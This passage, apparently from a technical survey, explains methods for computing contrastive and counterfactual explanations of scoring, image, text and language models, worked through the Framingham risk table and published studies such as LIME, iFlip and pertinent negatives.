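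"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a deliberately bad classifier that labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow in it and "husky" if there wasn't. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the decisive regions of each picture highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look, though the rise from 12 to 25 is large.

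This success seems to conflict with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which LIME and every other method did about as badly as guessing on images. But those experiments concerned single pixels, and snow covers a whole region. The students also had to recognise a pattern across several pictures, which is easier than judging one feature of one input. An auditor can reconcile the two results by treating an attribution as a suspicion to test. If the map highlights snow, she can replace the snow with grass and run the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a real case of a leak in medical data, involving patients' identification numbers. If a risk model seems to rely on such a number, she can change it and see whether the predicted risk changes.

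This kind of check requires access to the model. A patient who has only a letter can't rerun the model, so the letter needs to state at least whom the attribution compares him with.

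## Can a contrastive explanation be computed for a scoring model?

Whoever runs a scoring model can compute a contrastive explanation by searching for a change to a person's inputs that would have produced a different result. The explanation is the difference between the changed inputs and the real ones. For a points table, a program can find the best change and prove that no better one exists. With a neural network, it can usually find a good change but can't rule out a better one. In both cases, someone has to choose the foil, the alternative result to compare against, before the search begins, and this takes some thought when the result is a score.

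### Choosing a foil for a number

A program that sorts pictures into bees, flies and spiders has few possible foils. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) let the user name one, and otherwise use the model's second most likely class. They concede that this default may not be the contrast the user wants. Miller similarly argues that when people ask each other questions, no foil is inherently the right one.

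A numerical score doesn't come with a list of alternatives to contrast it with. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, point out that a numerical output can change after an arbitrarily small change in the input, so contrasting it with "any other number" tells the person almost nothing. For example, the 57-year-old man would have 17 points instead of 18 if his HDL cholesterol had been 50 instead of 47, which correctly answers "why 18?" but is no use to him.

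The obvious foil is a lower category, and the explanation depends on which one the man has in mind. In the Framingham table, the moderate category runs from 8 to 14 points and the low one ends at 7. To be moderate, he has to lose 4 points, and not smoking would be enough. To be low, he has to lose 11, which no single feature can do, since even his age can take off only 10. With his age fixed, he needs to change four other features. For example, he would have 7 points as a non-smoker with a blood pressure below 120 without medicine, cholesterol below 160 and HDL of 50.

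Another option is a particular value. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) asked what would have given a law student the average predicted grade, and what would have given a patient a diabetes risk score of 0.5. The model must be able to produce the chosen value. No man gets a risk of exactly 20% from the Framingham table, because 14 points mean 18.4% and 15 points mean 21.6%. For this reason, *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021) avoids requiring an exact value and suggests aiming near it or setting a maximum or minimum.

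A designer could also accept any output that differs from the real one by at least a fixed amount. Spooner and colleagues object that this makes the explanation depend too heavily on the amount. In their example, a model's output rises with a single feature, and a nearby input, $x_1$, meets the required rise. If the designer requires slightly more, $x_1$ just misses and the program reports $x_2$, which may be very far away, even though the model and the person haven't changed. The designer can't know in advance which amount is better.

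The same thing can happen to the man of 57. Suppose the clinic set the threshold for "high" risk at 18% instead of 20%. Then 14 points would count as high, and he would have to get down to 13. Not smoking would no longer be enough by itself, and neither would a blood pressure below 120. If he didn't smoke, he would also need, for example, an HDL of 50.

This objection is weaker when the decision uses a real threshold. If a bank refuses every applicant above a certain risk score, that cutoff is part of the decision, so the explanation should change when the bank moves it. The objection matters for outputs without a threshold, such as a price or a predicted age, because the designer has to invent one.

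Spooner and colleagues propose replacing the cutoff with a curve that gives each possible output a value as a foil:

$$\rho(y) = z^2 e^{-z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{y - f(q)}{w}$$

Here $f(q)$ is the real output, $y$ another output and $w$ the difference that the designer considers ideal. One version of the curve counts only higher outputs and another only lower ones. If the designer aims for a drop of 5 points, the man's best foil is 13 points. But 14 points still gets 92% of the maximum value, while 17 gets only 10% because it is too close, and 8 gets 20% because it is too far. A program that accepts any foil whose value is within 10% of the maximum will still include smoking in his explanation. The designer still has to choose $w$, but the curve keeps a small error in that choice from changing the explanation completely.

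### What the search can promise

Once someone has chosen the foil, the program has to search for an input that produces it. Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an input exists is, in general, NP-complete. Running the model on a proposed input checks it quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every model. Practical methods either rely on the model being of a simple kind or give up the guarantee of finding the best answer.

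The "best" answer can be the one that changes the fewest features or the one that changes the readings least in total. A weaker requirement is that no part of the change would have been enough alone. An answer that meets this requirement may still change more features than another answer that uses different ones.

### Removing words until the class changes

An early method came from online advertising. Companies don't want their advertisements to appear on pages with adult content, so an advertising firm uses a model to classify pages, and its staff have to explain to clients why the model blocked a particular one. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the page changes its class. For one page, the set had six words, including "adult", "enter" and "welcome". "Welcome" makes sense here because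 adult sites often greet visitors on an entrance page and ask them to confirm their age.

The data set contained 73,730 different words, so trying every combination was out of the question. Their program searches as follows:

1. Remove each word on the page separately and run the classifier again. Any word whose removal changes the class is an explanation by itself.
2. Take the word whose removal brought the score closest to the threshold, and try removing it together with each of the other words.
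3. Keep extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far, one word at a time, until the class changes.
4. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.

Martens and Provost prove that, for linear models, no explanation is shorter than the first one this search finds. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so removing the words that add the most gets the score below the threshold in the fewest removals. This guarantee does not hold for other models, because two words may matter only in combination, and a search that looks at one word at a time can miss them.

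They also tried to shorten the explanations by replacing several words with fewer others. This made the explanation one word shorter in less than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation. That suggests the quick search usually comes close to the best answer, though the check covered only some of the possible replacements.

With a limit of 30 words, the program could explain 84% of the classifications by a linear model and 82% of those by a nonlinear one. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words for the linear model and 11 for the nonlinear one. Some of the remaining pages had so much adult vocabulary that removing 30 words would not have changed their class. Pages that the linear model had wrongly classified as adult needed only 9 words on average, compared with 15 for pages it had classified correctly. A contrastive explanation tends to be long when the result is far from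 the threshold, which is a drawback for a patient with a very high risk.

The method depends on a default class for pages in which the model detects no evidence of adult content. Removing words moves a page towards that class, so the foil is "not adult". Martens and Provost say that explaining why a page was *not* classified as adult is a very different task, because often the only answer is that the page contained none of the countless combinations of words that would have led to that classification.

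For the 57-year-old man, the nearest equivalent to removing a word is setting a feature to zero points. Removing either age or smoking in this way changes his category, as does removing cholesterol and blood pressure together. But a program that only sets features to zero would not find that lowering blood pressure alone can also change it, because a reading below 120 is worth −2 points. Unlike a word, which is either present or absent, a reading can change by different amounts in either direction, so the program has to determine how far to change a feature as well as which one to change.

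### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues turn this into a problem that a computer can solve with the same tools that developers use to train neural networks. They look for a changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $x$ is the real input, $f$ the model and $y'$ the target output, which serves as the foil. The term $(f(x') - y')^2$ is zero when the changed input gives exactly the target and grows the further it misses. The term $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the changed input and the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target counts compared with moving far away. If $\lambda$ is small, the program stays near the real input and falls short of the target. It therefore solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of $\lambda$ until the output is close enough.

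Training a network adjusts its internal numbers to fit the data, but here the program keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the input. It starts with a random $x'$, finds a small change that would reduce the total, makes that change and repeats.

The search can stop at an input that no small change improves, even though a better one exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, which may still not be the nearest input that gives the foil. The other results are useful as alternative explanations, but someone then has to choose which one to show.

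Small steps also have to change the output. On the points table they usually don't, because the man gets 2 points for any blood pressure between 140 and 159. Spooner and colleagues raise the same objection for models built from many decision trees. Their own program doesn't need small steps, because it fits a statistical model to the outputs so far and uses that model to choose the next input to try. In a simple test with two features, it found its target after seven or eight tries. The search will reach the best answer if it runs long enough, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

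### Why the distance measure matters

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The program divides the change in each feature $k$ by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the feature's median absolute deviation, and adds up the results. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of people's values for the feature from the median value. Dividing by it makes a change of 10 count for much less in a feature that varies widely than in one that hardly varies.

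The program minimizes the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes, rather than the sum of their squares, because this tends to produce explanations with few features. Suppose that two features affect the score equally, and reaching the target takes 2 units of change in total. With squares, changing one feature by 2 gives $2^2 = 4$, whereas changing each by 1 gives only $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so the program spreads the change across both. Without squares, both options give 2. If one of the features then has a slightly stronger effect on the score, changing only that feature gives the smallest sum.

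Wachter and colleagues show the difference with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unweighted squares, the nearest input that gave the average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have. With the recommended distance, the explanation was "If your LSAT was 34.9, you would have an average predicted score". In all five cases they list, the recommended distance left the earlier grades unchanged. For the two black students, it changed their race as well as their exam score, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race.

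They also trained a network to estimate the risk of diabetes from eight features, including age and number of pregnancies. The explanations they show involve one or two features, for instance that a woman would have a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. The target was 0.5, so the search had stopped when the score was close enough. If 0.5 is also the threshold and the woman started above it, a score of 0.51 would not change the decision. A program that explains a decision should run the model once more to check that the decision changes.

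Miller complains that most programs print the changed input and leave the reader to find the difference. These examples also avoid that problem, because Wachter and colleagues' program prints only the features that changed.

The tendency to change few features is not a rule, as the points table can show. Suppose the typical spread among a clinic's patients is 12 for systolic blood pressure, 30 for total cholesterol and 10 for HDL (invented but plausible numbers), and the program may not change the man's age or smoking. Each of these changes brings him to 14 points:

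| Changed readings | Number of features | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 129, total cholesterol 199, HDL 50 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Blood pressure 119 | 1 | 2.17 |
| Blood pressure 129, HDL 60 | 2 | 2.63 |
| Total cholesterol 159, HDL 60 | 2 | 3.00 |

The nearest input changes three features, because three smaller changes add up to a slightly shorter distance than one large drop in blood pressure. Most patients would probably find "your blood pressure" easier to understand, but that explanation ranks second by distance.

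Smoking causes a different problem because it is a yes-or-no feature. More than half of the patients normally share the same answer to such a feature, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The designers then have to decide how much a change from smoker to non-smoker should count. The man's explanation cites smoking if they choose a value below 2, and his blood pressure, cholesterol and HDL if they choose a higher one.

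### Foil trees

Van der Waa and colleagues replace the model with something easier to read, as LIME does, but they use a decision tree instead of a linear model. A decision tree sorts cases by asking one question after another, such as "Does he smoke?" and "Is he under 50?", until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a label. Their program works in these steps:

1. Run the model to get the fact, and fix the foil.
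2. Collect or generate other cases and label each with the model's output. Cases that resemble the real one get more weight.
3. Train a tree on them to separate the foil from everything else.
4. Find the leaf that contains the person, then the nearest leaf labelled with the foil, counting the questions between the two.
5. Remove the questions that both paths share and report the rest, merging those about the same feature.

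For the man of 57, the tree might split first on whether the patient smokes and then, for smokers, on whether the patient is under 50. He smokes and isn't under 50, so he ends up in a leaf labelled "not moderate". The leaf for smokers under 50 is one split away, and the leaf for non-smokers is two away. The program's explanation would be that he is high rather than moderate because he is not under 50. If the tree had split on age first, the explanation would have been that he smokes. This method measures distance within the tree, not how much the patient would have to change.

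Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest leaf can be a poor choice because it may cover only a few cases or misclassify many of those it covers. They suggest giving more weight to accurate leaves, which would make explanations somewhat longer, but they didn't test this.

The tests covered three standard data sets, with four types of model for each. One data set, on heart disease, had 297 patients and 13 features. The explanations for it averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 rules, depending on the model. The trees agreed with the models fairly well, with scores between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a diabetes data set, the program sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, so it gave no explanation.

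Agreement of 0.86 is good for a summary of how a model behaves but less reassuring for a statement about one patient. The reported rule holds for the tree, but the model might still output "high" after the change. Running the model on the changed input would show whether it does. A rule such as "under 50" has an advantage over a single changed input because it gives the patient a range.

### Integer programming for scorecards

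Banks often use scorecards, which work like the Framingham table, with points for each range of a feature. Because there are only finitely many ranges, Navas-Palencia can state the search as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For the man of 57, a simplified version looks like this:

$$\min \sum_{i,j} c_{ij} z_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 18 + \sum_{i,j} (p_{ij} - p_i)\, z_{ij} \le 14, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} \le 1, \quad \sum_{i,j} z_{ij} \le \Theta$$

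The unknown $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the program moves feature $i$ into range $j$, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for that move is $c_{ij}$, for instance the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The man now has $p_i$ points for the feature and would have $p_{ij}$ after the move. His total must fall to 14 or less, each feature may move to at most one new range, and at most $\Theta$ features may change. To keep the program from changing a feature such as age, the designer sets all of its $z_{ij}$ to 0.

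A low enough limit $\Theta$ solves the problem of the three small changes. With his age and smoking fixed, the answer is still blood pressure, cholesterol and HDL when $\Theta = 3$, but it is blood pressure alone when $\Theta = 1$ or $2$.

Programs for solving integer problems can rule out whole groups of combinations without trying each one. When they finish, they have proved that no other answer needs a smaller change. They can also prove that no answer exists, which repeated random starts can never do. If the man asks why he isn't "low", and the program may change up to three features but not his age, it will report that no such change would make him "low".

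Navas-Palencia tried the method on applications for home-equity credit. The scorecard gave one applicant a 74.2% chance of default. If only one feature could change, the best answer was to raise the share of the applicant's accounts never in arrears from 83% to at least 97.5%, which lowered the chance to 48.4%. Each search for a single explanation of this case took less than a second. Very large problems may take minutes, though Navas-Palencia usually found good answers within seconds.

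The guarantee applies only to the criteria that the designer specified. Navas-Palencia also gives preference to changed inputs that resemble the applicants in the data, to avoid unrealistic combinations. With three changes, the applicant's chance of default was 47.8%. When the program could make four changes, it kept those three and raised the share of available credit in use from 28% to at least 31.5%, which increased the chance of default slightly to 48.9%. The fourth change is unnecessary as an explanation, and the program included it only because it made the applicant more typical. The answer is optimal by those criteria, but it would confuse anyone who read it as a list of reasons.

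### Exact search with a logic solver

Bezerra and colleagues treat the Framingham table as a logic problem. They write each row as a rule, such as "if age is at least 40 and below 45, then age points = 5", and give the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Z3 doesn't estimate, so its answers about the table are certain.

To find a contrastive explanation, the program starts with the desired category and adds the patient's real values one at a time. It keeps each value if the desired category is still possible and otherwise leaves it out, which means that feature has to change. Age and sex stay fixed.

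For the man of 57, the program might begin with smoking. A smoker of 57 can still be at moderate risk, so it keeps that value. It also keeps his blood pressure of 145, because he could still score 14 points if his cholesterol and HDL were both at their best. But with his cholesterol of 210 he would have at least 16 points, so cholesterol has to change, and HDL has to change for the same reason. The explanation is "your cholesterol and your HDL".

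If the program considers smoking last, it can keep everything else, and the explanation is "your smoking". Both explanations are correct and contain nothing superfluous, but "your smoking" has the fewest features. To guarantee the fewest, the program would have to test each feature alone before trying pairs, which is easy with a table this small.

The method identifies which features have to change but not what values they should change to. Bezerra and colleagues leave finding those values for future work. Wachter and colleagues, and Navas-Palencia, provide both the features and the values.

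### Two kinds of set for the same man

A logic solver can also find sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee the output whatever the other features are. Cuartas Granada and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain how sufficient sets and contrastive explanations are related. The points table can illustrate the relation if any of the man's features can change except his sex, which stays fixed because women have a different table.

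He becomes moderate if he loses 4 points. There are four smallest sets of features that can achieve this:

- {age}, because a man of 45 to 49 gets 6 points instead of 10
- {smoking}, because a non-smoker gets 0 instead of 4
- {blood pressure}, because an untreated reading below 120 gets −2 instead of 2
- {cholesterol, HDL}, because total cholesterol below 160 gets 0 instead of 2, and HDL of 60 or more gets −2 instead of 0

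Diabetes is missing because he already has the best value for it. Treatment for blood pressure is missing because it never lowers the points for a given reading.

His two sufficient sets, as before, are age, smoking and blood pressure with either cholesterol or HDL. Each contrastive set has a member in common with each sufficient set:

| Contrastive set | Shared with {age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol} | Shared with {age, smoking, blood pressure, HDL} |
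|---|---|---|
| {age} | age | age |
| {smoking} | smoking | smoking |
| {blood pressure} | blood pressure | blood pressure |
| {cholesterol, HDL} | cholesterol | HDL |

Every contrastive set must share at least one feature with every sufficient set. If two such sets had no feature in common, the man could keep all the values in the sufficient set, which would guarantee a high rating, and change only the features in the contrastive set, which could make his rating moderate. His rating can't be both high and moderate, so the sets must overlap.

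The relation also works in reverse. If we keep the value of at least one feature from every contrastive set, the features that remain free can't include a whole contrastive set, so changing them can't change the category. The features we keep therefore guarantee the category, and if none of them is superfluous, they form a sufficient set. Here we have to keep age, smoking and blood pressure, and either cholesterol or HDL, which gives the two sufficient sets above. In the same way, the smallest sets that share a member with both sufficient sets are the four contrastive ones. Logicians call this a duality, and programs use it to list all the sets of both kinds, since each set of one kind narrows the possibilities for the other.

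The relation depends on the foil. Cuartas Granada and colleagues treat all other results alike, so their contrastive sets explain why the output was this one rather than any other. That is enough here because none of the four sets can change the man's result to "low". If he had asked why he wasn't low, the program would have to combine "moderate" and "high" into one category and start again.

### All 22,000 Framingham inputs

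The Framingham tables for men and women allow 22,000 combinations of ranges, and Bezerra and colleagues used their program to explain all of them. About 78% of the sufficient sets contained five or more features. Of the contrastive explanations, 82% contained only one or two features, and 47% contained just one.

The two percentages don't cover the same cases. The sufficient sets cover all 22,000 inputs, whereas the contrastive explanations cover only moderate and high risks, since nobody can move down from "low". The program also couldn't change age or sex in a contrastive explanation, though both could appear in a sufficient set. And because the program doesn't necessarily find the fewest features, one change may have been enough in more than 47% of cases.

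Even so, the duality makes a large difference in length unsurprising, because a sufficient set has to include at least one feature from every contrastive set. The man of 57 has four contrastive sets with no features in common, so each of his sufficient sets must have at least four features. Any feature that could change the category alone must be in every sufficient set. A man can get anywhere from 0 to 15 points for his age, so age can often change the category alone, and it appeared in 98% of the sufficient sets.

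Blood pressure appeared in 44% of the contrastive explanations, cholesterol in 42% and smoking in only 13%. This doesn't mean that smoking matters less, because half of the 22,000 inputs are non-smokers, who can't lower their score by giving up, and the order in which the program considers the features may also have affected the counts. The percentages also don't describe real patients, because each input counts once, so a 32-year-old with the worst possible readings counts as much as a far more common kind of patient.

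The experiments show that contrastive explanations of scores can be short, but not that they help people. Van der Waa and colleagues used length as a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand and planned to test their method on non-experts later. Bezerra and colleagues write that their results improve clinicians' trust, but their study involved no clinicians or patients, and they list expert assessment as possible future work.

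## Can contrastive explanations be computed for models that read images or text?

Programs can compute contrastive explanations for models that read images or text, but changing one input at a time no longer works well. Each row of the Framingham table means something to a patient, so if a program lowers his blood pressure from 145 to 119, it can report that change as the explanation. But a small scan of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, none of which means anything by itself, and "because pixel 412 was black" doesn't explain why a program read a 3 rather than a 5.

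Looking for the smallest change can make this worse, because neural networks react to faint adjustments spread over many pixels. Researchers use this weakness to make adversarial examples, which are pictures that look the same as the original to a person but get a different label. Such a picture fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation, because it is close to the original and produces the foil, but the difference between the two pictures looks like noise.

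A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but words depend on each other. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, deleting a noun may leave nonsense, and replacing "dog" with "cat" may contradict the next sentence. Martens and Provost could remove individual words because their classifier treated a web page as a collection of words, without regard to order. A language model reads words in order, and a text full of gaps is unlike most of the text it was trained on.

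### What is present and what is absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, adapted the methods that produce adversarial examples so that the changes would make sense to people. For each input, their program finds a pertinent positive, which is a small part of the input that is enough by itself for the model to give the same label. It also finds a pertinent negative, which is a small addition that would change the label, so its absence helps to explain the label. The terms come from medicine and criminology. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of phlegm and chills suggests flu.

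In a white digit on a black background, black counts as "absent". To find a pertinent negative, the program may therefore only brighten pixels. It looks for the added brightness $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\, f(x_0, \delta) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\, \lVert x_0 + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, and $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. The function $f$ is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label. It stops falling once another label leads by a margin that the designer has chosen. The next two terms keep the addition small. As in the search on tabular data, the sum of absolute sizes favours changing few pixels.

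The last term keeps the changed picture realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures, in this case real digits. It rebuilds digits well and noise badly, so a large error means the changed picture no longer resembles a digit.

For one picture of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned it into a 5. For a 4, it was a line that would have made it a 9. A person can recognise both as pen strokes. The autoencoder also changed the pertinent positives. Without it, the pertinent positive for a 2 was a small piece of the tail. The autoencoder made the program keep a larger part of the curve, which is easier for people to read but more than was necessary for the network to recognise the digit.

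A pertinent positive guarantees the label only when the rest of the input is blank, while a sufficient set guarantees it whatever the rest contains. The 57-year-old man's age, smoking and cholesterol would give him 16 points if all his other features scored zero, which is enough for "high". But they aren't a sufficient set, because a blood pressure below 120 would lower his score to 14.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on invoices that a company's staff had labelled low, medium or high risk. The features included events such as a vendor having no street address, so "absent" had an obvious meaning. One invoice was high risk because the company spent an unusually large amount with the vendor, the goods were of a risky type and the vendor had only a PO box. It was also high risk because the vendor was not registered with the company and had no Dun & Bradstreet number, a standard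 business identifier. A list of the risk factors present would have left out these last two reasons, which the vendor might be able to fix.

Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's explanations and 88.2% of those from another attribution method. The pertinent positives' advantage over LIME amounts to fewer than two of the 45 invoices, so it is weak evidence that they were better. The experts were also judging whether the reasons suited the label, and reasons can suit a label even if the network didn't use them. Dhurandhar and colleagues got more convincing evidence by running the classifier on every pertinent positive alone and on every input with its pertinent negative added. As it should, the label always stayed the same in the first case and changed in the second.

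This method doesn't let a person choose the foil, because $f$ uses the highest score of any other label. For one invoice rated medium risk, the program found that "high" was closer than "low". It reported that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties, which explains why the risk wasn't high but not why it wasn't low. The designer could let people choose the foil by replacing the highest other score in $f$ with the score of the label they name.

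### Explaining the gap between two scores

Contrastive attribution starts with the foil. A classifier usually computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. An ordinary feature attribution divides up the score of the fact, while a contrastive one divides up the gap between the fact's score and the foil's:

$$\phi_i(s_P - s_Q) = \phi_i(s_P) - \phi_i(s_Q)$$

Here $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the scores of the fact and the foil, and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. The equation holds for methods such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, as long as both shares use the same baseline.

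Suppose a program labels a picture "beagle" rather than "foxhound" on the basis of three features (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Share of "beagle" score | Share of "foxhound" score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Short legs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Coat pattern | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The ears contribute most to "beagle", but the contrastive explanation omits them because they support "foxhound" just as much. The coat pattern slightly supports "beagle" but supports "foxhound" more, so it narrows the gap between the two scores. The short legs explain why the model predicts "beagle" rather than "foxhound".

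The method needs a score for the foil, which a network provides if it scores "low", "moderate" and "high" separately. The Framingham table produces only a single total, so the contrast has to come from the baseline.

Elisha and colleagues propose a test for saliency maps that show why a model chose one class over another. A program blanks out the most strongly highlighted pixels, first 10% of them, then 20%, up to 90%. Each time, it records the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If a map correctly explains why a model classified a picture as a husky rather than a shih-tzu, the probability of "shih-tzu" should rise relative to that of "husky" as those pixels are removed. Elisha and colleagues also allow the foil to be a group of classes, as in "why a husky and not other dogs?"

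In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a text classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts the text into. In their last step, most classifiers compute a score for each class by multiplying these numbers by that class's weights and adding up the results. If $h$ is the list and $w_P$ and $w_Q$ are the weights for classes $P$ and $Q$, the gap between the two scores is $(w_P - w_Q) \cdot h$, leaving aside any constants. Only the part of $h$ in the direction $w_P - w_Q$ affects the gap, because the rest adds the same amount to both scores.

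Suppose a program guesses people's professions from short biographies and represents one biography as two numbers, 4 for "works in a hospital" and 3 for "operates on patients". The weights for "surgeon" are 2 and 1, and those for "nurse" are 2 and −1, so the scores are 11 and 5. The first number adds 8 to both scores, so the method discards it and keeps the second. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings. To find out what the remaining part depends on, Jacovi and colleagues intervened on highlighted pieces of the text, or on concepts that people had labelled, and measured the effect on the choice between the two classes.

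Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why a language model predicted one word rather than another. Language models choose among tens of thousands of words, and each choice involves grammar, tense and subject matter. Comparing the predicted word with a foil separates these factors. After "The keys to the old cabinet", for example, the word "keys" should explain why a model predicts "are" rather than "is", but not why it predicts "are" rather than "were". The explanation can also be checked against a right answer known from grammar, which is rarely available for a risk score.

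### Concepts instead of pixels

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) explains the gap between a network's scores for two classes using concepts, which are larger units than pixels. A concept here is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that recurs across many pictures of a class. The method finds ten concepts for each class by approximating the internal numbers for every picture as a sum of ten patterns in different amounts. It then uses Integrated Gradients to divide the gap between the two scores among the ten concepts, with the absence of all ten as the baseline. Nobody has to define the concepts in advance, but someone has to look at example pictures to work out what each one shows.

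One test of the method used a standard image classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Beagle concept 9 was important for the "beagle" score but much less important for telling the two breeds apart. Beagle concept 2 counted strongly in favour of "foxhound". An ordinary list of important concepts would have presented both only as evidence for a beagle.

Dividing up the two scores separately showed why the network confuses the breeds. Several important concepts raised both scores substantially, so their effects partly cancelled out, like those of the drooping ears in the invented example. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often, more of the same concepts raised the "beagle" score while barely affecting the foil's. A developer can learn from this that the network has plenty of evidence that the animal is a hound, but little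 that separates the first two breeds.

To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts or the two most important concepts for the class. The advantage over removing the class's most important concepts was larger when the aim was to find evidence for the foil, as expected, because a ranking for a single class doesn't show which concepts favour the other one.

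The ten patterns reproduce the network's internal numbers only approximately, so Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of each share. The order and direction of the concepts were more reliable. In their experiments, the concepts came only from the fact's class, so a pattern that occurs in foxhounds but never in beagles might not be among the ten, even though its absence could be the best answer to "why not a foxhound?" Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent negatives cover that case.

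### Rewriting a text until the classifier changes its answer

For text, a language model can keep the changed input realistic, as the autoencoder does for digits. It rewrites whole phrases, so the result is still readable. But the rewritten text isn't guaranteed to make the classifier output the foil, so someone has to run the classifier on it to check.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built this check into a program called iFlip:

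1. Give a language model the text, the classifier's label and the desired label, and ask for a minimal edit.
2. Run the classifier on the edited text. If it gives the desired label, stop.
3. Otherwise, return the text to the language model with feedback, and repeat up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words with the largest attributions or a written critique from the language model. The tests covered film reviews, news articles sorted into four topics, and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the classifier predicts whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The next table compares iFlip with written critiques to FIZLE, an earlier method that prompts the model for a single edit and doesn't check the result. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits for both. Similarity measures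 how close the edited text is in meaning to the original, up to a maximum of 1.

| Edited text | FIZLE: label changed | FIZLE: similarity | iFlip: label changed | iFlip: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | 92.4% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| News article | 41.6% | 0.71 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| Premise | 40.2% | 0.90 | 56.6% | 0.82 |
| Hypothesis | 53.4% | 0.93 | 68.0% | 0.86 |

For film reviews, iFlip is better on both measures. For news articles, it changes the label far more often, but the low similarity suggests that it often rewrites much of the article. If almost everything in a sports report has to change before the classifier labels it business news, the reader learns little about which parts decided the label. The percentages also include changes to any other label, so with four topics, some of the edited articles may have received a label other than the foil.

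Sentence pairs are harder because the label depends on how the two sentences relate. Wang and colleagues found that telling the language model which words had the largest attributions worked less well for sentence pairs than other feedback did. Replacing the word that matters most to the classifier doesn't necessarily reverse the logical relation between the sentences.

The iFlip paper concludes that feedback generally helps, but its comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking and trying again. With the smallest language model, FIZLE changed the label of 31% of news articles, while iFlip changed 74% without any feedback and about 74% with written critiques. For premises, pointing to randomly chosen words worked better than any single type of real feedback. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further editing sometimes undid it.

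Three people rated edits of ten news articles for overall satisfaction on a six-point scale. iFlip's edits averaged 5.1, and those of two earlier methods averaged 2.9 and 2.7. The difference is large, but with so few raters and articles it is only a first indication.

### Can a language model say what would have changed its own answer?

In iFlip, one model writes the edits and another makes the decision. When a language model makes the decision, it seems simpler to ask that model what would have changed its answer. A clinician who gets a "high risk" rating from a chatbot can ask what would have made it "low", and will get a fluent reply. To test whether the reply is true, researchers give the changed case to the same model in a new conversation. They call the reply valid if the model then gives the predicted answer.

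Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on six datasets. When the researchers simply asked for a changed text, the share of valid answers varied widely. On short film reviews, six of the seven models gave valid answers at least 84% of the time. On predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, the larger Gemma model always gave valid answers, while the smaller Llama model did so only 6% of the time. On school mathematics problems, no model exceeded 13%. The researchers also had the models first name the decisive parts of the input and then change only those. On mathematics, this raised one Mistral model from 0% to more than 70%, but all the others were at 10% or below.

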